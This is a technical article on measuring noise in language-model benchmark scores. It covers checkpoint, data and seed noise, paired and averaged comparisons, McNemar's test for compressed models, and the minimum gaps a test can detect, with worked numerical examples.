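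According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model can write different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, both through commercial services and on one's own hardware. Kübler and colleagues trace such differences to rounding errors, which depend on the hardware, the software and even the other requests processed at the same time. These errors can grow much less when a test compares the probabilities of a few fixed options than when a model writes a long answer.

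Results on HellaSwag suggest that the formula can also be wrong for this kind of test. Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 70% on it, and the formula predicts a standard error of 0.46 points at that score. The values in *Eval-Arena* are only about half as large. The formula predicts a smaller error for models with a higher average, but they would have to score about 93% or more for the prediction to match *Eval-Arena*.

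### A conversion for deterministic scoring

If neighbouring checkpoints disagree less often than unrelated models, it seems natural to increase the curve noise estimate accordingly. The following conversion is derived and has not been tested directly. It assumes that answers flip independently, that flips in both directions are equally likely, and that the models have similar accuracy.

Let dₙ be the disagreement rate between neighbouring checkpoints and dᵤ the rate between the two unrelated models. With curve noise σ, the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, which under these assumptions equals √(dₙ/N). The difference between the unrelated models has a standard error of √(dᵤ/N). Dividing one by the other gives

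SE(unrelated) = √2 × σ × √( dᵤ / dₙ ).

For example, suppose that neighbouring checkpoints disagree on 4% of 1,000 questions and the unrelated models disagree on 16%. The curve noise should be 0.45 points, which gives a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference between neighbours. The standard error for the difference between the unrelated models is twice as large, or 1.3 points, because the square root of 16/4 is 2. The curve noise should be estimated from successive differences, and the disagreement rate should be measured over the same gap between checkpoints.

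A developer who has both models' answers knows dᵤ, and should calculate √(dᵤ/N) directly instead of using the curve. The conversion is still useful for checking its assumptions and for seeing how far a curve understates the noise. If √2 × σ is well above √(dₙ/N), the flips are not independent.

In that case, adding variances is safer than multiplying, as with the correction for data noise. Suppose the curve noise in the example were 1 point instead of 0.45. The difference between neighbours would then have a variance of 2.0 squared points, of which independent flips account for only 0.4, leaving an excess of 1.6. The conversion would give 2.8 points for the unrelated models. Their disagreements alone give an expected variance of 1.6, and adding the excess brings it to 3.2. The noise is then √3.2, or 1.8 points, which is more reasonable if shifts of the same size could affect the comparison.

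### Trying the conversion on ARC Challenge

ARC Challenge offers a rough test, because Heineman and colleagues report its checkpoint noise and *Eval-Arena* reports the noise between different models. For one-billion-parameter models, the highest and lowest scores among the final 30 checkpoints were 1.7 points apart. The range of 30 independent, normally distributed scores averages about 4.1 standard deviations, so the curve noise has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, and the noise in the difference between two scores has one of about 0.59.

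If flips are independent, a standard deviation of 0.59 points on 1,165 questions corresponds to disagreement on about 47 answers, or 4%. Different models disagreed on 16–21%, so the conversion multiplies the curve-based error bar by 2.0 to 2.3. Without the conversion, a developer would call two unrelated models different at a gap of about 1.2 points, although the measured threshold is 2.3 to 2.6.

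This calculation shows that the curve is a poor substitute here, but it can't confirm the conversion, because the 4% comes from the curve itself. A proper test requires counting how many answers change between neighbouring checkpoints, and published results don't include that count for a whole benchmark. About 47 changed answers would be consistent with independent flips, while only 20 would mean that many of the changes went the same way.

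Another model of similar size gives a different factor. For the OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation on ARC Challenge was 2.1% of the average score. If that average was 40%, the curve noise was 0.84 points and the noise in a difference was 1.2 points. That would be about the same as the noise in a difference between unrelated models, so no correction would be needed. Some of this variation may be a trend, which Heineman and colleagues did not remove. Either way, a factor of two calculated from one run can't simply be applied to another run on the same benchmark.

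On MMLU the conversion fails for some models. The 7-billion-parameter model had a relative noise of 2.3%, which independent flips could produce only if the model scored below about 12%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The 2.3% probably contains an outlier. The 32-billion-parameter model had a relative noise of 1.2%, which would require a score of no more than about a third, implausibly low for a model of that size. A trend or a shared shift must have added to the noise, and multiplying it by a ratio of disagreement rates would make the result worse.

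### How quickly checkpoints diverge

As the distance between two checkpoints grows, their disagreement rate should rise from the rate between neighbours towards the rate between unrelated models. How fast it rises is largely unknown. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements in *Scoring What Matters*, made while looking for a way to spend less on scoring when comparing checkpoints.

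Their method, CAFA, skips scoring when two checkpoints give exactly the same response to a prompt, because that response adds nothing to the difference between their scores. To make such matches more common, the researchers used coupled sampling. It reuses the original model's response for the later checkpoint as often as the two models' probabilities allow, without changing how often either model produces any given response.

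For one training run of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they compared the original model with checkpoints saved after 2, 8 and 32 steps. They drew 64 pairs of responses for each of 32 prompts. The last column is calculated from their percentages, assuming that no response appears in more than one draw.

| Training steps | Scores that CAFA could skip | Approximate share of identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
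| 2 | 84.9% | 92% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 72% |
| 32 | 4.1% | 8% |

After 32 steps, the two models hardly ever wrote the same response, even with a sampling method designed to make them match. With ordinary independent sampling, the study's main experiments had almost no scores to skip. Checkpoints on a pretraining curve are often a thousand steps or more apart, so it is risky to assume that neighbours give identical text. However, the number of steps isn't a reliable measure of distance, because its effect depends on the learning rate and the training method.

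These figures can't be used as disagreement rates, because two differently worded solutions may both be correct and the study used open-ended prompts that a judge graded from 1 to 10. In separate runs with a smaller model, almost every response had changed after 250 steps of reinforcement learning and CAFA could skip only about 6% of the scores, yet the average grade had risen by only about a third of a point. The study shows how soon checkpoints stop producing the same text, but not how soon their scores become as noisy as those of unrelated models.

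For related models, coupled sampling also cancels some of the prediction noise, because it makes the luck in A's answer and the luck in B's depend on each other. The law of total variance, as applied so far, treats them as independent. In Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, coupling reduced the noise in the measured gains to between 0.72 and 0.77 times its usual size with the same number of responses. The benefit depends on how much the two models' responses still overlap, so it would be small for unrelated models.

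### Why related models gain more from averaging

The substitution works because related and unrelated pairs of models have similar total noise when each question gets one sampled answer. For example, if a related pair with r = 1/6 and an unrelated pair with r = 1/2 have the same prediction noise, the unrelated pair's total noise is only about 10% larger. Randomness in the sampled answers accounts for most of the noise in both pairs.

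Averaging several answers to each question reduces that luck and exposes the difference between the pairs. With unlimited answers only the data noise would remain, and the smallest detectable gap would shrink by a factor of

√(1 + r²) / r.

That is 2.2 for the unrelated pair and 6.1 for the related one. These figures agree with Wang's project notes, which say that reducing prediction noise usually lets researchers detect effects 2 times smaller between unrelated models and more than 6 times smaller between related ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the training-curve data suggest a limit of 1.9/0.22, or nearly 9.

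| Answers per question | Unrelated pair (r = 1/2) | Related pair (r = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 times smaller | 1.9 times smaller |
| 16 | 2.0 times smaller | 3.4 times smaller |
| 36 | 2.1 times smaller | 4.3 times smaller |
| 100 | 2.2 times smaller | 5.2 times smaller |

Averaging more than 16 answers per question adds little precision when the models are unrelated, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions. A comparison of two recipes that start from the same checkpoint can keep gaining precision well beyond 16 answers. Related and unrelated pairs therefore need different error bars when answers are averaged.

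Averaging can also reveal a difference that isn't important. Wang imagines two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly with probability 60% and 61%. With enough answers per question, averaging would reliably detect the one-point gap. But if each model answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

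## From one training run to repeated runs

The comparisons so far show whether one set of weights scores better than another. But a developer choosing between two recipes usually wants to know whether recipe B would win again if they retrained both models with new random seeds.

More answers and more questions are enough to test whether one checkpoint is better than another, because both sets of weights are fixed. Testing whether one training recipe is better also requires an estimate of the seed noise, because the comparison covers all the models each recipe could have produced, and one run of each recipe is only one sample. A company needs this estimate if it plans to train a much larger model with the winning recipe, but not if it will simply release the winning checkpoint.

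On a fixed set of questions, the score of a run at checkpoint t is

Sₜ = m + g + eₜ.

Here m is the average score over all the runs the recipe could have produced, g is how far this run lies above or below that average, and e is the fluctuation between checkpoints. Over a short stretch of training g hardly changes, so it drops out when we subtract neighbouring scores, just as the luck of the question draw does. Curve noise therefore measures e and misses g. The scores of two single checkpoints, one from each of two runs of the same recipe, differ with a variance of

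2 × (variance of g + variance of e).

Suppose g and e both have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference between the two checkpoints then has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the estimate from curve noise alone would be 0.85. Averaging the last 20 checkpoints of each run nearly removes e, if the fluctuations are independent, but leaves g unchanged. The true standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.87 points, while the estimate from the curve falls to 0.19, less than a quarter of the true value.

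### Twenty runs of one model

To find out how g and e are related, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models on the same mixture of data. Ten differed only in their random initialisation and ten only in the order of the training data. For each run they averaged the scores of the last 20 checkpoints, then took the standard deviation of these averages across ten runs. This measures g with most of the checkpoint noise removed.

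The researchers compared the result with the noise of the last 20 checkpoints for each benchmark. Across benchmarks, this checkpoint noise correlated with initialisation noise (R² = 0.82) and data-order noise (R² = 0.86), compared with the 0.95 for noise over a whole run. The paper therefore recommends using checkpoint noise instead of seed noise. This saves considerable compute, since training the 20 models took 23,000 GPU hours.

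As before, a high correlation between curve noise and seed noise identifies the noisy benchmarks, but it doesn't mean the two are equally large. In this invented example, the correlation is perfect in both cases.

| Benchmark | Curve noise | Seed noise, case 1 | Seed noise, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Y | 0.5 points | 0.25 points | 1.5 points |
| Z | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

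In the first case, adding the seed noise would widen the error bar for two single checkpoints by 12%. In the second, the correct error bar would be more than three times as wide as the one from the curve. Both cases would justify using curve noise to choose steady benchmarks, but only the first would justify using it to compare recipes. Heineman and colleagues plot the noise sizes but don't list them, so we can't tell from the published numbers which case is closer to the truth. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is also typically off by about 24%, which would weaken the correlations even if the true ratio were the same for every benchmark.

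Their work on choosing training data gives a hint that checkpoint noise is often the smaller problem. They ranked 25 training datasets with small models and checked how often pairs came out in the same order with one-billion-parameter models. Averaging the last five checkpoints at both sizes raised agreement from 62% to 77% for the average score over 30 tasks, but made little difference for many single benchmarks. Agreement rose from 71.1% to 72.3% on HellaSwag and fell from 82.9% to 82.0% on ARC Challenge. The remaining disagreements could come from seed noise, or from datasets that really rank differently at different model sizes.

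### How large is seed noise?

An earlier study, by Madaan and colleagues in 2024, did publish the sizes. They measured seed noise as the spread between their ten 7-billion-parameter runs on 13 benchmarks, including two versions of MMLU, and proposed that developers should believe a gain from a new dataset or setting only if it exceeds that noise. They found that seed noise was generally well below the 95% confidence interval of a single score.

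That comparison makes seed noise look smaller than it is, because a 95% interval extends nearly two standard errors to either side. The table shows the interval divided by 1.96, so that both figures are in the same units. BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, MATH contains competition problems, and Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge.

| Benchmark | Seed noise | Standard error of one score | Ratio |
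|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 points | 0.47 points | 0.4 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 points | 2.03 points | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 points | 1.40 points | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 points | 0.44 points | 0.9 |
| TriviaQA | 0.45 points | 0.42 points | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 points | 0.53 points | 1.1 |
| MMLU, standard form | 0.57 points | 0.37 points | 1.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.87 points | 0.55 points | 1.6 |
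| MATH | 0.23 points | 0.14 points | 1.6 |

As with checkpoints, this ratio cannot exceed 1 if answers change independently. The ratios for the last three benchmarks are well above 1, so many answers must have changed together from run to run. The ratios for the two factual tests are so close to 1 that estimation error could account for the excess. All ten models were trained with the same data order, so the figures leave out any extra noise from changing it.

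Wang studied seed noise by comparing training runs in pairs. If seeds changed the answers independently, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly. More than that did on Natural Questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag. This matches the order of the two benchmarks in the table, but it may not be separate confirmation, because Wang thanks Madaan, among others, for question-level data. The pairs also overlap, which makes them less informative than the same number of independent comparisons. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so one unusual run affects nine of them.

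A significant difference between two seeds can be correct as a claim about the two checkpoints, since one model may actually be more accurate. It becomes a false alarm only when a developer uses different recipes for the two runs and attributes the difference between seeds to the recipe. On a benchmark like Natural Questions, a paired test at a 5% threshold would produce such false alarms more than 5% of the time, even if prediction noise and data noise were both estimated correctly.

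Wang objects to judging a gap between scores by seed noise, because it omits data noise and because a seed that makes training fail could produce an enormous difference. Madaan and colleagues reply in effect that the confidence interval of a single score is too wide for comparing two data mixtures, and that seed noise is closer to what a developer needs. On HellaSwag, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.6 points to stand out from the seed noise, but by 1.3 points if we treat their confidence intervals as independent.

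Both objections are sound, and pairing partly answers them. When two recipes are similar, pairing removes most of the data noise from the difference between their scores, so seed noise is close to the right error bar. But if recipe B adds a lot of medical text, its advantage will vary from question to question, and the developer has to add the data noise of that difference to the error bar.

### Are lucky runs better models?

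A run that scores above its recipe's average may have produced a better model or may have been lucky with the particular test questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated these two possibilities for image classifiers. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% on the test. Some exceeded 95%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

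Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After short training they did. After 64 passes the relationship had nearly vanished. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run was no better than average. Training many times and keeping the best seed would have raised the test score without producing a better classifier.

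The next step was to test whether the mistakes on individual images were independent. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If the mistakes are independent across images, the variance of the score between runs is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of images. This is the per-question estimate from before, applied to repeated training runs instead of repeated answers. For the 64-pass networks it predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Pairs of images showed the same pattern. Of all runs, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% another, so independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%.

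The small gap between 0.145 and 0.149 is informative, because a run that is truly better makes fewer mistakes on many images at once. Jordan proves that

n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance predicted from independent mistakes)

is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole population of similar images. In the notation used for checkpoints, this quantity is the average covariance c between questions. For the 64-pass networks the true accuracy varied by only 0.033 points between runs, which accounts for about a twentieth of the variance in test scores.

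This gives a way to estimate part of the seed noise from only two runs. If mistakes are independent, two runs that disagree on a fraction d of N questions have an expected seed noise of √(d/2N). For example, if two runs disagree on 12% of 1,000 questions, the estimated seed noise is 0.77 points. The estimate leaves out any variation in true quality, which takes many more than two runs to measure.

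For tests with two classes, Jordan derives an even simpler estimate that requires only the error rate:

variance between runs ≈ error rate / 2n.

The derivation assumes that the share of runs choosing a class matches how often that class is correct. For instance, of the images that 30–40% of the networks call "cat", 30–40% should be cats. The formula predicted the noise on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10 with an R² of 0.996. At high accuracy, it nearly agrees with Wang's rule for language models. For a score of 90%, Jordan's formula gives a variance of 0.050/n, and Wang's gives 0.045/n for the prediction noise of one model.

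### When some runs really are better

Jordan found that the seed changed true accuracy much more when training was short, when fine-tuning was unstable, and when the test data differed from the training data. With only four passes through the training data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 that independent mistakes would have produced.

The fine-tuning experiment used two sizes of BERT. Jordan trained each of them 1,000 times to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning.

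| Training | Standard deviation of test scores | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Subtracting the variances leaves about 0.8 points of chance variation on the test questions for both BERT models. The models differ almost entirely in how much their true accuracy varies across seeds, so keeping the best of several seeds was a sensible strategy for BERT-Large but nearly useless for BERT-Base.

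To study shifted data, Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their true accuracy on similar photographs varied by 0.034 points, about as little as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object, it varied by 0.257 points. Jordan did not determine why it varied more on the drawings.

Applying the result for fully trained image classifiers to language models is risky. Pretraining resembles the exceptions in some ways. Developers often stop while the model is still improving, and a benchmark of exam questions looks little like most of the text the model learned from. The ratios above 1 in Madaan and colleagues' data also rule out fully independent mistakes on some benchmarks.

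The distinction affects how a developer should spend an evaluation budget. Adding questions reduces the part of seed noise that comes from luck with individual questions. If some runs are truly better than others, their scores will differ even on a very large test, and the developer will need more runs to find out which recipe is better on average.

### Repeated runs in 2026

Three studies from 2026 found the more troublesome kind of seed effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting differences between training datasets. They then trained one Qwen3.6 configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data.

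| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or recipe. They estimated the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at about twice that. The control required one additional run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

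The low score came with a shift that affected the whole run. The model trained with seed 43 often failed to give its answer in the requested form, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace such swings in logic scores to changes in how readily a model answers "unknown". In one configuration, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other kinds of statement. Other properties were much steadier. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

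Three runs are enough to reveal a problem of this size but too few to measure it precisely. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value is 4.4 points, reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. If it is 2.3 points, three runs of each recipe would be enough for the larger effect. A difference of 6.9 points between two ways of organising the training still held, because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair.

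In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied between seeds by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings like those in the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. A developer who tested only on recordings like the training data would have concluded that the seed didn't matter. This is the exception Jordan found for shifted data, but the effect here is much larger.

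The study also broke the errors down by speakers' ethnicity. For the group with the highest error rate, scores from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% confidence interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. A range of six values and a 95% interval are different measures, so their widths aren't directly comparable. If the scores are roughly normal, the seed noise is about four times the sampling error when both are converted to standard deviations.

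Ginjala and colleagues then tested whether more test data would help. They measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups, first on 2,333 recordings and then on 8,998. The confidence interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. More training data did reduce the effect of the seed on most measures, so a developer can't assume that the seed noise from a small experiment applies to a larger one.

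Loss curves can hide differences of this kind too. In *ATMA*, Akbar (2026) trained a model with 378 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested it on texts of up to 256,000. Three runs ended with almost the same loss on short texts but behaved very differently on the longest ones.

| Run | Loss at 2,000 tokens | Loss at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8126 | 10.77 |
| 2 | 2.8128 | 9.90 |
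| 3 | 2.8160 | 4.07 |

These runs do not isolate seed noise. Akbar had not recorded a common seed, run 3 used a different type of processor, and run 1 processed its data in larger portions. Evaluating two of the models again with another software version gave the same results, so the difference between the runs lies in the trained weights. Whatever caused it, the difference did not show up in the loss on short texts. A smooth and repeatable training curve on one test is weak evidence that runs will agree on a very different one.

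### How two runs grow apart

Two runs with the same seed can still end up as different models. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that a tiny change in the starting weights led to as much variation as a new seed. Jordan confirmed the result but found that it depended on the length of training. For the same reason, initialisation noise and data-order noise may not be additive. If either one alone is enough to send a run down an unrelated path, varying both may produce little more variation than varying one.

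In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed this process in language models. They copied a checkpoint, changed the copy's weights by about one part in 100,000, and continued training both versions on identical batches of data. In a model with 77 million parameters, the two versions' predictions soon differed in many cases when they made the change at step 2,000, but the versions stayed nearly the same when they made it at step 4,000.

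Scores changed much less than individual answers did. One change at step 2,000 flipped 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from right to wrong or wrong to right. Both versions still scored exactly 56.0%, so 14 answers must have improved and 14 worsened. This tie is not especially surprising, because 28 independent flips would cancel out exactly about 15% of the time and would typically move the score by only 2.6 points. Identical scores therefore don't show that a second run has reproduced the first.

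The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that had already been trained extensively. The table compares the two models after 200 further steps. The figures for OLMo are averages over several checkpoints and kinds of change, while those for the small model come from a particularly sensitive checkpoint.

| What changed after 200 steps | Small model, sensitive checkpoint | OLMo, average |
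|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token | 35.7% | 2.3% |
| Benchmark answers | 16.2% | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the benchmark |
| Longer generated texts | 99.2% | 34.3% |

These figures matter because developers often compare recipes by training variants from the same checkpoint. On a test of 1,000 questions, independent changes to 16% of the answers could move the gap between two identical recipes by about 1.3 points, while changes to 1.5% would move it by at most 0.4 points. Variants of a well-trained model may therefore have far less seed noise than models trained from scratch, at least while the additional training is short.

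Real variants are rarely trained on identical batches, however. When Liu and colleagues changed the order of the data in the small model, the loss on held-out text differed by about 0.5, compared with less than 0.06 after a small change to the weights. A new data order pushes the two versions apart at every step, not just once as a small change to the weights does.

A developer can measure the relevant noise by repeating each continuation from the shared checkpoint with several data orders, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole training run. The estimate applies to recipes used on that checkpoint and may not carry over to another checkpoint. In Liu and colleagues' small models, the most sensitive point came at step 1,500 with one seed and at step 3,500 with another.

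## Judging whether a small change in score is real

The evidence needed to show that a two-point gain is real depends on whether the claim is about a single checkpoint or a training recipe. The steps below combine the estimates of curve noise, data noise and seed noise.

1. State the claim. Decide whether it concerns two checkpoints, two variants or two recipes, and whether it extends to questions outside the test.
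2. Estimate the curve noise from successive differences over a stable stretch of each run, and add the two runs' variances to get the noise in a gap.
3. Estimate the data noise from the answers to individual questions, and add its variance.
4. Compare the models question by question on the same questions.
5. If prediction noise is the larger part, average several answers per question and recalculate the error bar.
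6. If the claim concerns a recipe, repeat the training with new seeds.

If curve noise alone could easily explain the gap, accounting for data noise as well can only weaken the evidence that the gap is real, so the developer may as well skip to averaging. If the model has no training curve, the developer starts at step 3.

### The procedure with numbers

Suppose a developer starts two training runs from the same checkpoint, one with recipe A and one with recipe B, and tests both on 1,000 questions, sampling one answer per question. At the last checkpoint, A scores 50.0% and B scores 52.5%. The first claim to judge is that B's last checkpoint is better than A's at questions of this kind.

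Successive differences give a curve noise of 1.1 points for each run, so the gap has a noise of 1.6 points. In the stored answers to individual questions, B alone is right on 145 and A alone on 120, which also gives a paired standard error of 1.6 points. The two figures agree, so data noise is probably small for this pair. By either estimate, the gap of 2.5 points isn't yet significant.

The developer then collects eight answers per question from each of the two checkpoints. For the difference on a single question, the repeated answers give a prediction variance of 0.24 and a data variance of 0.024, so the noise ratio r is about 0.3 and averaging is worthwhile. The standard error falls to

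√( (0.24/8 + 0.024) / 1,000 ) = 0.73 points.

The averaged scores are 50.1% and 52.2%. The gap has shrunk slightly, but its z-score is now 2.9, so the developer can be fairly confident that B's checkpoint is better.

B's lead may still come from a lucky run, so the developer repeats both continuations with three new data orders. The four A runs score 50.1, 51.0, 49.6 and 50.5, and the four B runs score 52.2, 51.0, 51.9 and 50.9, so the average gap is 1.2 points. The scatter between runs gives this gap a standard error of 0.44 points. Adding the data noise of 0.49 points in quadrature raises the standard error to 0.66 points.

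| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 |
| Curve noise only | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 |
| Paired, eight answers per question | 2.1 points | 0.7 points | 2.9 |
| Four runs of each recipe | 1.2 points | 0.7 points | 1.8 |

The developer has good reason to release B's checkpoint, but not yet to use recipe B for a much larger model. The last error bar is slightly too wide, because part of the data noise is specific to each run and averages out over the four runs. But four runs give only a rough estimate of the scatter, so a threshold of 1.96 is too low. Collecting more answers per question would help little, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the runs and the choice of questions.

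### Two runs on SWE-bench Verified

Wang applies the same steps to the two real runs from one checkpoint on the 500 questions of SWE-bench Verified. B's lead is not significant if Wang treats the scores as independent. Pairing raises the z-score to 1.7, which chance alone would match or exceed about 9% of the time. Also averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raises the z-score to 3.5, which chance alone would match or exceed about one time in 2,000.

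That increase is close to the one expected from the noise ratio. With r at about 1/6, the variance of the difference should fall from (1 + 1/36) to (1/5 + 1/36) times the prediction variance, which would multiply the z-score by 2.1 and bring it to 3.6 if the gap stayed the same. The noise therefore seems to have been nearly independent across the five checkpoints. If the answers had stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next, averaging would have raised the z-score less.

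Averaging over checkpoints also changes the claim slightly, because it compares the two runs over a stretch of training, while eight answers from one checkpoint measure only that checkpoint. Someone about to release the final weights should test those weights. Each recipe was run only once, so even a z-score of 3.5 doesn't show that B's recipe would score higher again if both were rerun.

Wang's figures for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, show how much each step contributes for a typical pair of models scoring about 50%. The last column is calculated from the one before it and is explained below.

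| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance | True gap detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points | about 16 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points | about 11 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | about 3–6 points |

Pairing and averaging help equally when used alone, because data noise and prediction noise are about the same size at this score. A developer who does both needs a lead of only three to seven problems, compared with 18 for the unpaired test. Wang notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired 95% confidence intervals of around seven points. By that method, two models have to differ by about ten points for the difference to count as real, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

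A developer can reliably detect only true gaps that are larger than the significance threshold. If the threshold is eight points and B is really eight points better, the measured gap will fall below the threshold half the time. For 80% of tests to detect a true gap, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors. This is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84, because a normally distributed measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value only 20% of the time.

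### Compressed models and McNemar's test

A company that compresses a finished model has no training curve for the compressed version. It often evaluates both versions at temperature zero, so repeating the evaluation also reveals little about the noise. For this case, Kübler and colleagues adapt a statistical test that McNemar published in 1947.

The test uses only the questions on which the two versions disagree. Let b be the number that only the original gets right and c the number that only the compressed version gets right. If compression did no harm, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in n = b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads:

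p = ( C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n) ) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n. The result is exact, so the test works even when there are too few disagreements for a z-score. It is one-sided because it looks only for losses, which halves the p-value compared with a test for a change in either direction. A company should therefore settle on the one-sided test before it sees the scores.

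The models that scored 50 and 52 on 100 questions split their disagreements 7 to 5. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in 12 tosses 39% of the time, so p is 0.39. A split of 4 to 0 gives p = 0.06, and 5 to 0 gives p = 0.03. So if one model wins every disagreement, there must be at least five of them for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Kübler and colleagues' main example is a compressed Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 0.79 percentage points lower than the original over 25,282 questions. The two models' results differed on 9% of the questions, or about 2,280. Only the original was correct on roughly 1,240 of these, and only the compressed model was correct on roughly 1,040. If either outcome were equally likely, a split this uneven would almost never occur (p = 0.000017). The z-score is about 4.2, compared with 1.8 if the two scores are treated as independent.

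A high disagreement rate does not by itself mean that a model got worse. Running the original model again changed 1.3% of the results, and switching hardware or software changed up to 2.8%, but none of these changes caused a significant loss. Another compressed version of the same model changed 8.7% of the results, nearly as many as the version that lost 0.79 points, yet it scored 0.04 points higher than the original. The disagreement rate determines how noisy the score gap is, while the size of any loss depends on how many more results changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

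The smallest loss that the paper presents as a detection, 0.29 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, rests on weaker evidence. The paper combines the results from several benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test treats all questions as one large benchmark and gives p = 0.025.
- The "max drop" test asks whether the worst loss on any single benchmark is larger than chance would produce, and gives p = 0.046.
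- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values of the benchmarks and gives p = 0.076.

Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of its three p-values is below 5%, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. They also compared 17 variants. If no variant were worse than its original, and the results were independent, at least one would still have a pooled p-value of 0.025 or lower about 35% of the time. The 0.29-point loss may well be real, but a company that cared about it should test the model on new questions. This objection doesn't apply to the 0.79-point loss, because its p-value is much smaller.

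Since questions on which the versions agree don't affect the statistical test, developers can save money by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times at a low temperature on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The results on 5,604 questions never changed. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86–89% of the disagreements with two compressed versions, which should lower the z-score by only 6–7%. The shortened benchmark is useful only for detecting losses, because its average score no longer reflects the model's accuracy on the full set of questions.

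McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per question. When a developer has averaged several answers or used graded scores, the paired standard error still works. Kübler and colleagues also provide a permutation test for such scores. They found it more effective than converting graded scores into passes and failures, which loses information.

### How large a loss could the test have found?

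A result that isn't significant may mean that the models are equally good or that the test was too small. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, propose that researchers calculate in advance which losses their test could find. For one answer per question, a disagreement rate d and N questions, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of

2.8 × √( d / N ).

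The table applies this formula to three disagreement rates. A rate of 25% is typical of two models that sample their answers and score about 50%.

| Questions | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 14.0 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

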